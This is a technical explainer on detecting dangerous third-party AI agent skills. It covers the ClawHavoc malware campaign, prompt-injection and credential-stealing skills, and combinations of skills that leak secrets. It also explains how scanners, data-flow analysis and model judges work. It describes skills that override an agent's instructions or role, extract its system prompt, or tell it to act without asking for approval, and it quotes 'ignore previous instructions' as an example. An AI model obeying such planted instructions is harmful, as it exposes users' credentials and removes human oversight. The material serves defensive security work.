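# Detecting Dangerous Third-Party Agent Skills: Scanning Before Import, Thresholds by Agent Class, and Quarantine

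## What an agent skill is and what it can do once installed

An agent skill is a package of written instructions, scripts and reference files that an AI agent loads to do a particular task, such as filling in a PDF form or cleaning up a sales spreadsheet. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and write files, run commands, call online services, and use the passwords and keys its owner has given it. Organisations install skills to give their agents procedures without having to write them in-house. Many of these skills come from public or private catalogues called registries, and almost anyone can publish in the public ones.

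A skill runs with the permissions of the agent that loads it, so a dangerous one can reach everything the agent can. Before import, organisations run skill scanners, which are programs that examine a skill and report whether it looks dangerous. After import, they monitor their agents for unusual activity and sometimes stop an agent or a skill until a person reviews the evidence. Scanners miss some dangerous skills and flag some harmless ones. Behaviour that is normal for an agent that researches markets may be alarming in one that pays invoices.

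Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the agent skill format in October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* and published it as an open standard that December. Other developers' agents, including Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cursor and the open-source OpenClaw, now load the same packages.

### The parts of a skill and how an agent loads them

A skill is a folder whose only required file is a text file named SKILL.md. Under the Agent Skills specification, this file opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and describes, in at most 1,024 characters, what the skill does and when to use it. Optional fields cover the licence, the software the skill needs, and a list of tools labelled "allowed-tools". The instructions follow the header in ordinary prose, with no restrictions on format. The folder may also hold scripts the agent can run, reference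 documents it can consult, and assets such as templates or lookup tables.

The agent reads all this in stages. At start-up it loads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (tokens are the words or word fragments that language models read). When a task seems to match a description, the agent loads that skill's full SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files only if the task requires them. In Anthropic's example of a PDF skill, a user asks for help with a form. The agent reads SKILL.md, follows a pointer to a second file about filling in forms, and then carries out the task. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts a form's fields, and the agent can run this script without reading it or the PDF.

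Staged loading saves space in the model's context window, the text available to it at any moment. It also means that the agent chooses a skill based on a few lines written by the skill's author, and may run code it has never read. An agent can open a bundled script as a reference document if the instructions suggest it, but ordinarily it just runs the file and sees only the output. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a security analysis of the format, slightly overstates this by saying that the model never sees a bundled script's code.

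A skill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can include commands in SKILL.md that run on the user's machine before the model receives the text. The model receives only the commands' output, so an organisation cannot rely on it to detect a suspicious command before it runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, administrators can switch this feature off for skills from most sources.

### Skills, plugins and MCP servers

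People often use "skill", "plugin" and "MCP server" loosely for anything that extends an agent. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and tools, and an MCP server is a program that provides such a connection, for example to a company's database. A skill contains instructions for carrying out a task. Anthropic's *Skills explained* (2025) assigns database access to MCP and rules such as "always filter by date range first" to skills. The two can overlap, because a skill can include scripts, which can open their own connections.

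OpenAI's *Plugins* defines a plugin as a package of skills, MCP configuration, or both. Its example is a folder containing one skill for searching documentation and the address of the MCP server that the skill uses. Approving a plugin may therefore mean approving several skills at once. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the bundled skills become available as soon as the user installs the plugin.

The older ChatGPT plugins had the same name but worked differently, and they were safer for the user's computer because none of their code ran there. An MCP server may run remotely or on the user's own machine. Skills run in a managed environment when a developer uses them through Anthropic's API, and directly on the user's machine under Claude Code.

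### Why installing a skill is a security decision

When a skill's instructions direct the agent to run a command, the agent runs it with its own access to files, the command line and the network. Approval settings may interrupt this, but less often than users expect. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) explains that once a user has set an "always allow" rule for a command, they will see no prompt when a newly installed skill calls for the same command.

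The allowed-tools list in the header names tools the agent can use without asking while the skill is active. It is easy to misread as a limit, but Anthropic's documentation states that the field "does not restrict which tools are available". In the documentation's example, a skill for saving changes to a code repository lists three commands of the version-control program Git, which the agent can then run without a prompt. If the skill's instructions also told the agent to open a customer file and send the contents to a web address, its ability to do so would depend on the ordinary permission settings. An administrator who wants to block a tool has to write a deny rule in those settings. Because the skill's author writes the list, a stranger can use it to ask for broad access in advance. Anthropic advises users to review the skills in a project before they mark the project as trusted.

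Gandhi and colleagues include the same point in their threat model. If a skill uses a tool outside its declared set, that mismatch is worth reporting, but the use is not by itself unauthorised.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) states that identical skill text can carry different capabilities on different hosts. A capability is a kind of action a skill can take, such as reading files, using credentials or sending data over the network. A skill for summarising supplier emails has few capabilities that matter on an agent that can only read one mailbox. It deserves much closer scrutiny on a billing agent that also holds the keys to the payment system. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, writes that installation "results in complete control over the agent's identity", because nothing isolates the skill from the agent's authority. That is a fair description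 of an agent that runs on a personal computer with every permission open, but it is too strong as a general rule. Codex keeps applying the user's approval settings after a plugin is installed. Claude Code offers modes that isolate the file system and the network, although the user must turn them on and they did not exist when the skill format first appeared.

An organisation also cannot simply refuse every skill with powerful capabilities. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 readable skills from ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, for signs of twelve privileged capabilities. They found signs of at least one in 85% of the skills and of four or more in 25%. Signs of running commands appeared in 58%, and signs of network access in 57%. Their detector matched patterns in text, and a web address could be enough to count as network access, so the figures don't measure harm or what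 the skills do when they run. But a rule against sensitive capabilities would probably exclude most of the registry.

### The size of the public registries

*Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, the registry SkillsMP indexed over 4 million SKILL.md files, SkillNet held over 500,000 skills and ClawHub over 85,000. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) put SkillsMP at 1.6 million around the middle of the year. The 4 million figure counts files, and Chen and colleagues had to remove duplicates when they searched several registries together, so the number of distinct skills is probably smaller by an unknown amount.

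ClawHub's growth is the best documented. *ClawHavoc* (2026), an audit of the registry by the security company Koi, counted 2,857 skills at the start of February 2026. Xiong and Zhang's snapshots show 33,399 on 20 March, 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. That is roughly a 24-fold rise between February and July, though growth slowed after the spring.

Public scrutiny has not grown to match. In the June snapshot, 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment, and half had 515 downloads or fewer. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) sampled 6,309 listings from SkillsMP and ClawHub and found 2,392 different publishers. A company that takes ten skills from these registries may well be trusting six or seven strangers. Chen and colleagues also warn that a skill published in one registry has not necessarily passed another's review.

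### ClawHavoc

The campaign that made skill security a practical concern took place on ClawHub in the first weeks of 2026, when anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company, the first malicious skill appeared on 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts released 386 more, 354 of them from a single account.

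Most of the skills posed as popular utilities, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, video summarisers and automatic updaters, or used misspellings of ClawHub's name. Their long, professional-looking documentation included instructions to install a helper program before first use. The helper was malware that stole saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. A few skills worked differently. One presented as a weather assistant did fetch the weather, but it also sent an outside address the agent's configuration file, which contained its keys to paid AI services.

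Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February. Its researcher Oren Yomtov, working with an OpenClaw agent, had audited every skill on the registry and validated each finding. ClawHub's operators removed most of the malicious skills, added a button for reporting others, and later introduced automatic scanning. On 5 February, 60 packages from one account were still live, with a total of 14,285 downloads, although downloading a package does not necessarily mean running the malware. Unit 42 found that the method was still in use on 17 May, when an account published two skills for stock-chart users that used the same false prerequisite to deliver new malware.

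Published counts of the malicious skills vary by a factor of more than three. Koi found 341 among the 2,857 skills live at the time of its audit and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which is the source of the "over 300" figure in other accounts. Antiy CERT counted 1,184 packages, under 12 author accounts, in ClawHub's historical repository as of 5 February, including types of attack that Koi had separated from the main campaign. The likely reason for the gap is that Koi examined only available skills, while Antiy also counted packages that were no longer available. The four days between the counts cannot explain much of it, because Koi's update of 16 February still gave only 824, when the registry had passed 10,700 skills.

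Koi's first count gives 12% of the registry. Dividing Antiy's 1,184 packages by the 3,498 skills it found on the platform would give a meaningless 34%, because most of the 1,184 were no longer on the platform. All these figures also reflect very few attackers. Two accounts supplied 1,067 of Antiy's 1,184 packages, and two accounts likewise supplied 81% of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues gathered from public sources.

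### Four measures of a detector

The share of dangerous skills among all those examined is the base rate, and it is one of four numbers needed to judge a scanner. Suppose an organisation examines 100 skills, of which 10 are dangerous, and its scanner gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

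The base rate is 10 in 100, or 10%. Recall, the share of dangerous skills that the scanner flags, is 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless skills that it flags, is 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision, the share of flagged skills that are dangerous, is 8 of 17, or 47%. Some authors, including Xiong and Zhang, call recall "sensitivity" and report "specificity", which is 100% minus the false-positive rate.

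Readers most often confuse the false-positive rate, which is 10% in the example, with the share of alarms that are false, which is 53%. Precision also depends on the base rate. If only 2 of the 100 skills were dangerous, a scanner with the same recall and false-positive rate would on average flag 1.6 dangerous skills and 9.8 harmless ones, and its precision would fall to about 14%.

These numbers all depend on which skills people judged to be dangerous. Two annotators labelled 180 ClawHub skills for Xiong and Zhang and flagged 69. They flagged any skill with a definite concern that warranted human review, whether or not its author meant harm. Limiting the definition to malice could have produced a smaller number and changed the measured performance of every scanner in the study.

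## Malicious skills, careless skills and skills that are unsafe together

Gandhi and colleagues name three kinds of danger in agent skills. A *malicious skill* contains harmful instructions or code that someone put there deliberately. A *vulnerable skill* has a weakness that its author introduced by mistake. A *composite vulnerability* is a weakness that appears only when an agent uses two or more skills together, each of which is harmless or only slightly risky by itself.

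A billing agent might use a skill to read supplier invoices. If the skill's script sends the agent's payment keys to the skill's author, the skill is malicious. If its instructions tell the agent to follow any directions printed on an invoice, the skill is vulnerable, because a dishonest supplier could print a direction to change the bank details, even though the skill's author never intended that. The skill might instead only save invoices in a folder, while a second skill publishes that folder on a portal open to all suppliers. Each skill works as described, but together they show each supplier its competitors' prices.

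The right response depends on the kind of danger. An organisation that finds a malicious skill should remove it and work out what it has already taken. A vulnerable skill may need only one corrected line. A composite vulnerability may be fixed by changing either skill or installing the two on separate agents. But it is rarely possible to tell what an author intended from the files a scanner examines, and many scanners report everything suspicious under one heading.

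### How the definition changes the count

Published estimates of the share of skills that are dangerous range from under 0.2% to over a third, mostly because researchers counted different things.

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected skills from the registries skills.rest and SkillsMP in December 2025. Their scanner, SkillScan, flagged 26.1% of the 31,132 skills they ran it on. They use "vulnerability" to cover malicious code, carelessly written insecure code, and patterns that could enable harm even if nobody intended it, and they state that their scanner cannot reliably tell these apart. The term applies both to a skill that harvests passwords and to one that installs a software library without specifying an exact version. They found high-severity patterns, which they think strongly suggest malicious intent, in 5.2% of skills.

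A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a team with several of the same members, studied the same two registries using a narrower definition. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, they called a skill malicious only if it showed a harmful behaviour, such as stealing credentials, and its implementation pointed to intentional abuse. Of 98,380 skills, 4,287 matched suspicious patterns. The team ran these in isolated containers containing fake credentials, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers reviewed those by hand and judged 157 to be malicious, or 0.16% of the total. This is a minimum, because the team ran only skills that had matched a pattern, each for no more than 60 seconds at a time. Even so, SkillScan's high-severity share is more than 30 times larger, which suggests that a high-severity rating is a poor guide to intent.

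In February 2026, the security company Snyk published a scan of 3,984 skills. Snyk found potential security flaws in 36.8% of them, the figure Gandhi and colleagues cite, and confirmed 76 malicious payloads, the figure Guo and colleagues cite. If each payload was in a different skill, 1.9% of the skills were confirmed malicious. The two figures are easy to confuse. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists Snyk's post under a title that includes "1467 malicious payloads". Since 1,467 is 36.8% of 3,984, "malicious" in that title seems to cover every flagged skill.

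The count of vulnerable skills also depends on how strict the test is. Gandhi and colleagues count a weakness only if the behaviour is a working part of the skill, content the user does not control can steer it, and the result goes beyond what the user authorised. Their scanner reported weaknesses in 43 of 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills, and three outside analysts confirmed most of the findings.

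| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 3,984 | Any potential security flaw | 36.8% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Any malicious, careless or risky pattern | 26.1% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | High-severity patterns | 5.2% |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 1,587 | Weaknesses that outside content can exploit | At most 2.7% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious payloads | About 1.9% |
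| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Confirmed intentional abuse | 0.16% |

The samples also differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, an organisation should decide which danger it is scanning for before it uses a base rate from any of them. For malicious skills alone, a base rate between 0.2% and 2% looks reasonable in ordinary times, though the ClawHavoc campaign briefly raised ClawHub's rate to about 12%. An organisation that also wants to catch careless skills should expect a higher rate, depending on which weaknesses it will tolerate.

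### What malicious skills do

Guo and colleagues built MalSkillBench, a collection of 3,944 malicious skills, to test scanners on a wider range of attacks than criminals have published so far. They classify each attack first by where the harmful part is located. In code injection it is in a script or block of code, in prompt injection it is in prose that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions, and in a mixed attack it is split between the two. For example, the instructions might have the agent download a file that a script then uses to do the damage. Neither half has to look fully malicious, so a reviewer who reads the scripts and the instructions separately may approve both.

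They then list 15 behaviours in two groups. Nine harm the computer or its data:

- sending files to an outsider
- stealing credentials
- downloading and running remote code
- installing malware
- arranging to survive a restart
- opening a remote command line for the attacker
- encrypting files for ransom
- using the machine's resources, for instance to mine cryptocurrency
- gaining higher privileges

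An attacker can do any of these with code or by instructing the agent. The remaining six target the agent's reasoning and work only through instructions. They give the agent a new role, switch off its safety rules, override its earlier instructions, extract its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), redirect its goal, or insert biased or false content into its answers.

Guo and colleagues also distinguish several ways of inserting an attack into an ordinary skill: four for code, three for instructions and three for mixed attacks. Code and mixed attacks can each deliver nine behaviours and instruction attacks 15, which gives 9 × 4 + 15 × 3 + 9 × 3 = 108 types. Real examples of most types are scarce, so the researchers had a language model write 3,757 candidates and ran each one in a sandbox. They kept the 3,214 that passed, which were 94.5% of the code attacks, 91.9% of the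 mixed attacks and 75.8% of the instruction attacks. The last figure overstates how often instruction attacks succeed, because they passed whether the agent obeyed them or recognised and refused them. This rule is sensible for a collection of malicious skills, since a skill that one agent refuses may work on another.

The collection also includes the 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub. These are far less varied, since two accounts supplied 81% of them. In 607 (86.3%), the user or agent had to install a fake prerequisite first, as in ClawHavoc. About a third targeted cryptocurrency. Once installed, most behaved like ordinary malware and differed only in their disguise. A malicious software package usually runs when someone installs it, but a malicious skill runs during a task, when reading a password can look like part of setting up a login.

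Just 12 of the 703 targeted the agent's goals, identity or order of instructions. Guo and colleagues describe two skills that recast the agent as an independent being and used a script to rewrite its prompt so that it would promote an outside project and recruit other agents. Another skill they describe added a command to the agent's settings that made every later session fetch and run the attacker's code, and deleting the skill would not have removed the command.

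The 1.7% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of all attacks that are of this kind, because the researchers started from public reports of malicious skills and then looked for others by the same accounts. This method favours prolific attackers and leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that manipulating the agent through its instructions was one of two dominant strategies among their 157 skills, although more than half of those skills came from a single attacker.

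### Weaknesses left in good faith

Gandhi and colleagues examined popular skills from 75 GitHub repositories. The analysts confirmed 53 findings, which represented 41 separate weaknesses in 23 of the repositories. None of the affected skills was malicious. Twenty-one weaknesses let an outsider's content determine what code or commands the agent ran. Eight let an attacker get around a required approval, and five let an attacker plant instructions that the agent would follow in later sessions. The rest exposed data or allowed writing to sensitive folders. The analysts rated 41 of the 53 findings as low in severity and only one as high. Every repository had more than 20,000 stars, so popularity does not guarantee that a skill is free of such weaknesses.

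One example comes from Streamlit, a toolkit for building data applications. Its skill for adding features tells the agent to build whatever is described in an issue (a request or bug report filed with the project) and to "Be fully autonomous". These instructions help a developer who wants the work done without interruption, but they also let whoever writes the issue direct an agent that will not stop to ask.

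### An installer and a quoted attack

Some skills are hard to place under these definitions. Suppose a skill for converting documents tells the agent to download a script from a web address and run it immediately. The address is unpinned, meaning that it returns whatever its owner currently has there, not a fixed version. Gandhi and colleagues give this as an example of a vulnerable skill, because honest developers often install software this way. Attackers do this too. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) sorts 82 hidden malicious skills by goal and classes 34 as installers, some of which used this kind of one-line command. One presented its download as a "driver package".

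A reviewer cannot tell from the command alone which kind of skill it is, and has to check the address and what it returns. Gandhi and colleagues' scanner makes an exception for code that comes from the official distribution channel of the tool the skill names. This is a reasonable way to avoid hundreds of needless alarms, but the skill still depends on the security of someone else's website. If an attacker takes over the address, the skill will deliver malware even though its own text has not changed. The skill would still be vulnerable rather than malicious, because its author did nothing wrong. An organisation can avoid guessing at intent by requiring a fixed version and a checksum, a short code that changes if the file does.

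The opposite problem arises when a security skill teaches an agent to recognise fraudulent messages and quotes "ignore previous instructions" as a warning sign. The skill is neither malicious nor vulnerable, because nobody intended harm and it does not tell the agent to obey the phrase, but a scanner that searches for the phrase will flag it. SkillScan flagged 67.4% of the skills for security work and for testing defences, and Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this figure includes both real weaknesses and the legitimate functions of security tools.

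Gandhi and colleagues deal with this by having a language model read the surrounding text. A sentence that tells the agent to run commands from a web page is a weakness if it is an instruction, and harmless if the skill presents it as something to avoid. Labelling the sentence an "example" does not prove it is harmless, because another file in the skill could tell the agent to carry out the examples. The reviewer therefore has to read the whole skill, including the reference files.

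### How two acceptable skills can leak a password

Gandhi and colleagues illustrate a composite vulnerability with two skills by different authors. A backup skill copies the user's server login keys and cloud credentials into a recovery archive in a shared folder. A debugging skill prepares reports for technical support by uploading recent files from the same folder to a public website. Its author assumed that the folder would contain only diagnostic files. An attacker can exploit the two skills without modifying either, by writing instructions on a web page that the agent reads during an unrelated task. If the agent follows the instructions, it runs the backup skill and then the debugging skill, which makes the credentials public.

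Separate scans would show that the backup skill has access to secrets but no way to send them off the machine, and that the debugging skill uploads data but contains no secrets. The permission settings might not help either, because the user may have allowed both file access and uploads. Gandhi and colleagues argue that approving two skills does not authorise every transfer of data between them. Even without an attacker, a user who made a backup and then asked for a support report could publish the keys by accident.

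The example is hypothetical, but in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents carry material from one skill into another in harmful ways. Their benchmark, SCR-Bench, runs agents in sandboxes and counts a trial as harmful only if the simulated environment changes. It covers three mechanisms.

The first is capability flow, in which one skill finds a target and another acts on it. Across 150 pairs of skills and nine models, agents caused harm in 33.6% of trials when they had both skills, in 1.4% when they had only the skill that acts, and in none when they had only the skill that finds targets. The rate with both skills ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4, so the same pair can be much more dangerous on one agent than on another.

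In trust transfer, a skill that reviews software endorses something harmful, and the agent then installs it. Across five models, endorsement raised the average rate of harmful installations from 1.1% to 83.9%. Trust transfer fits Gandhi and colleagues' definition poorly, because the software was harmful before the endorsement and scanning it alone might have revealed that.

Authorisation confusion occurs when an agent mistakes advice for permission. Agents approved 15.7% of risky requests when the surrounding context was unrelated, 27.0% when it included an ordinary description of a related task, and 34.0% when another skill had given strongly worded advice. Most of that increase appeared without a second skill, so combining skills seems to add only about seven percentage points.

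### Two ways of finding dangerous combinations

The Composite Analysis module in Gandhi and colleagues' scanner addresses this problem by mapping the connections among all the skills on an agent. It links a skill that writes a file to any skill that reads it, as with the shared folder in the backup example. It does the same for other shared settings, and it links skills that call each other by name. A language model then proposes links that appear only in the skills' prose. The module searches the map for dangerous routes, such as one from a skill that reads secrets to one that sends data out, and a model checks each route against quotations from the files.

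The researchers adapted SCR-Bench to test it on 1,325 sets of skills, 668 of them risky. Composite Analysis found 665 of the risky sets and wrongly flagged nine of the 657 harmless ones, for 98.7% precision and 99.6% recall. A language model that simply read each set found nearly as many risky sets, 657, but also flagged 362 harmless ones. The mapping and checking therefore help mainly by avoiding false alarms.

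Results may well be worse in practice. Half of the test sets were risky. If only one in a hundred were, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 42%. Two of the module's seven rules also describe hand-offs that closely resemble those in SCR-Bench, and no other public benchmark with labelled combinations was available to check whether the rules work as well elsewhere. In a separate five-run experiment on capability flow and authorisation confusion alone, average recall was 95.4%.

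Gandhi and colleagues also checked each of their 1,587 public skills against all the others and found two composite vulnerabilities. The first combines a skill that retrieves old conversations with one that posts to Slack. If an old conversation contains an attacker's hidden instruction, the agent may retrieve it and send private information to Slack. The two skills share no file and neither refers to the other, so only the language model proposed the link. An agent running GPT-5.2-Codex followed the hidden instruction in two of 12 runs, and one running GLM-5 did so in seven. The second vulnerability combines a news-feed monitor with a tool for diagnosing login problems. An attacker's feed item can cause the agent to send a login token to the attacker's address. This happened in five of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and six of 12 with GLM-5.

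Wang and colleagues take a simpler approach with their system, SkillReact. They record which of eight capabilities each skill has and look for ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Of 1,520 skills from ClawHub, 869 each contained a forbidden combination. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and in 22.25% of these the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

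Most of these matches were false alarms. SkillReact detects capabilities by matching patterns in text, so a phrase like "no API keys needed" can count as access to credentials. One researcher reviewed a sample of 200 matches with the help of two language models. After weighting the results by how common each combination was, the team estimated that 18.2% of matches were real risks. If matches within a pair tend to be right or wrong together, about 4% of all pairs would be risky. The reviewer saw the models' answers before deciding, which may have influenced the result.

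This rate is far higher than the one Gandhi and colleagues found. Their 1,587 skills form about 1.26 million pairs. If 4% were risky, there would be about 50,000 dangerous pairs, but they reported two. The two studies took their skills from different places, and nobody knows how many combinations Composite Analysis missed, but the studies' different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues count a risk as real if both skills have the relevant capabilities and misuse is plausible. Gandhi and colleagues require evidence that one skill's output reaches the other and leads to something the user did not authorise. An organisation that used the looser definition to block skills would block many harmless pairs.

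Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows a limit of counting only the skills' capabilities. They gave six models the same request to download and run a program, and varied which skills were installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, and in 11 of 18 with a pair that SkillReact flags as dangerous for this purpose. The request mattered more than the pair. The calculation should therefore also include the capabilities an agent has from its own tools.

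SkillReact's practical contribution is a check that takes less than a millisecond when someone installs a skill. It adds the new skill's capabilities to those of the skills already installed and looks for forbidden combinations that were not there before. It blocks the installation if a new combination is critical and warns if it is less serious. However, once an agent's skills can together read files and send data, this part of the check will not flag that combination again when someone installs another skill that does either. The second part, which lists every risky pair involving the new skill, is therefore more useful to a reviewer.

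### What to scan

Before import, an organisation should scan the new skill by itself and then scan it again together with the skills and tools of the agent that will use it. The first scan is still needed to find malicious code and careless instructions. The second must be specific to the agent, so a registry cannot run it for a customer, because the registry has no record of what else the customer has installed.

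Xie and colleagues would go further and assess the path an agent takes from one skill to the next. *SkillFuzz* (2026) comes closer to this by comparing an agent's plan when certain skills are active with its plan when none are. But the path depends on the task and the model, so it can't be known until the agent runs. A scan before import can only list possible paths, and monitoring has to identify the one the agent takes.

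The number of possible paths also grows quickly. Adding one skill to an agent that has 30 creates 30 new pairs to check and 435 new groups of three. Checking pairs is manageable, but checking larger groups soon is not, and SkillReact does not attempt it. It is easier to give each agent only the skills its job requires. If the backup skill and the debugging skill run on separate agents with no shared folder, there is no path between them.

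## Reading a skill before import: rules, model judges and declared behaviour

Most skill scanners begin with static analysis, which examines a skill's files without running them. Some search for suspicious patterns, some trace where data goes, and some ask a language model, called a model judge, whether the skill is dangerous. Many combine these methods. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes Cisco's Skill Scanner as using signatures of known threats, code inspection and an optional language model.

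To compare them, suppose a billing team wants to install an invoice formatter written by a stranger. According to its description, the skill reads invoices from a project folder, applies the company's layout and saves the results as a compressed archive. Its script reads the invoices and saves formatted copies but never compresses them. It also reads the agent's key to the payment system and sends that key to an outside web address.

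### Pattern rules

A pattern rule searches for text or code that often appears in dangerous skills, such as a command that downloads a script and runs it. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* lists 68 patterns in 17 categories for its scanner, SkillSpector. Scanners then turn the matches into a decision. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) examines several scanners, including skillscan-security, which blocks a skill if a match triggers a designated blocking rule or if the combined score reaches 70. In the invoice formatter, one rule might match the line that opens the key file and another the line that sends a web request.

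Rules are fast, give the same result every time, and are easy for a person to check. Gandhi and colleagues ran all their fixed checks on a typical skill in 0.04 seconds, while a language model took 5.3 seconds to review the instructions. But a rule matches only what its author anticipated. If the script sends the key through an unusual software library, the rule for web requests may not match. Rules also check the two suspicious lines separately, and a legitimate skill that pays invoices would contain both.

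Prose is harder still, because the same words can have opposite effects. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, studied instructions that reduce human oversight of an agent. "Push without confirmation" reduces oversight as a step in a workflow but protects it in a list headed "Never". They estimate that about one in 17 English-language skills contains an instruction that loosens oversight, usually to let a task run without interruption. The two open-source scanners they tested caught at most 46% of these instructions, and fewer than 40% of the flags were correct. When Sanko and Tian gave their definitions to the language model behind the scanners, it caught 61%, and 71% of its flags were correct. Part of the problem was therefore that the scanners had the model look for attacks, and an instruction not to ask for approval is usually not an attack.

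### Tracing data through the code

Data-flow analysis connects the two suspicious lines in the invoice formatter. It starts from sources, where sensitive or untrustworthy data enters a program, and looks for paths to sinks, such as network requests or commands, where that data could do harm. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) counts a path only if the data doesn't pass through a sanitiser, a step that makes it safe, such as a check that rejects unexpected input.

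The analyser first labels the contents of the key file as secret. When the script copies the key into a variable, the variable gets the same label. When the script combines that variable with an invoice number to make a message, the message gets the label too. The script then passes the message to a function that sends it over the network, and the analyser reports the whole path, with line numbers.

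Gandhi and colleagues label data by confidentiality, which determines whether it may leave, and by integrity, which determines whether it may control an action. The text of a public web page is not confidential, so a skill can send it anywhere, but its integrity is low, so the skill should not run it as a command. If their scanner cannot tell what a function does, it assumes that the output still depends on the input. According to *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), analysers of this kind estimate the largest set of effects a script could have, and treat code they cannot summarise as capable of anything. These analysers miss less, but they also report paths that no real run would follow.

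Gandhi and colleagues' method traces data only in Python, JavaScript and shell scripts, and it cannot follow code that a script downloads or assembles while running. An agent using a skill also writes many of the commands itself. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats* describes attacks that take effect when the agent's command line interprets such a command, before any of the skill's code runs, so tracing that code cannot reveal them. In one run of an experiment in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), an agent following 40 skills issued 93 commands. Only 3.2% of them appeared word for word in the skills' documents, and 36.6% were of a kind that the documents did not contain.

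### Model judges

A model judge can read the prose and the code together and assess whether an action suits the skill's purpose. For the invoice formatter, it might flag the payment key as unnecessary for changing a layout. A rule can flag this mismatch only if its author anticipated invoices and payment keys.

Gandhi and colleagues have their judge determine whose content controls each action and whether the action goes beyond what the user authorised, which is a narrower task than deciding whether a skill is bad. The judge must quote the exact passage that supports each concern. It has no tools and is prompted not to follow any instructions in the skill. These precautions are necessary because a skill is itself a set of instructions, and a malicious author can address some of them to the judge. Gandhi and colleagues did not test how well the precautions work against skills written to do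 this.

Model judges also skip some skills. This one skipped 34 of the 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories because their instructions exceeded 120,000 characters. Gandhi and colleagues' scanner marks such reviews as incomplete, and an organisation should not treat them as passes. A judge's answer can also vary between runs, and a judge may pass dangerous code that comes with a plausible excuse.

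### Behavioral Integrity Verification

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) combines the three methods in a system called BIV, which compares two sets of capabilities for each skill. The declared set, *D*, contains the capabilities that the skill's descriptions and other metadata disclose. The actual set, *A*, contains those that BIV finds in the skill's code and instructions. BIV never runs the skill, so *A* may not fully match what the skill does in use.

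The mismatches are undeclared capabilities that the skill uses (*A* minus *D*) and declared capabilities that it does not use (*D* minus *A*). Several other tools make a similar comparison, including *SkillProbe* (2026) and the analyser in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026).

Both sets draw on the same list of 29 capabilities in seven families, and each family has a severity:

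| Family | Capabilities | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Network (4) | Make web requests; open other outgoing connections; accept incoming connections; download and run code | High |
| Files (7) | Read project files; read sensitive files; read the home folder; write; write to sensitive places; list; delete | Medium |
| Processes (4) | Run a program; run a shell command; evaluate code; evaluate code built while running | High |
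| Environment (3) | Read particular system settings; read them in bulk; read sensitive ones | High |
| Encoding (3) | Convert data to base64 text; encrypt; compress | Medium |
| Credentials (3) | Read; create; transmit | Critical |
| Instructions (5) | Override other instructions; conceal actions; change the agent's identity; act silently; direct the agent to send data out | Critical |

A parser reads the structured fields and a language model reads the descriptions to find the declared set of capabilities. Code analysers examine the scripts and a language model reads the instructions to find the actual set. The model must quote matching text from the skill for each capability it reports, a requirement that removed 5.7% of its claims.

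BIV also records data-flow chains, each with a source, any transformations and a sink. It flags four combinations in particular: reading data, encoding it and sending it out; downloading a file, saving it and running it; running code hidden by encoding; and moving data from a file to another file or the network without disclosing the transfer.

For the invoice formatter, the comparison would look like this:

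| Set | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Declared (*D*) | Read project files; write files; compress |
| Actual (*A*) | Read project files; write files; read credentials; transmit credentials; make web requests |
| Undeclared (*A* minus *D*) | Read credentials; transmit credentials; make web requests |
| Unused (*D* minus *A*) | Compress |

The unused capability is probably an unfinished feature or a line copied from another skill. The undeclared capabilities are much more worrying, especially because BIV would also record a chain from reading the credentials to making the web request.

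### The rule that overrides a lenient judge

BIV then uses the sets and chains as evidence to reach a verdict. A model judge receives this evidence with the skill's text and labels the skill safe or malicious. BIV also calculates a risk level from the evidence alone, using a fixed rule. It labels the skill malicious if either the judge does so or the risk level is high or critical, so the judge can't cancel an alarm raised by the rule.

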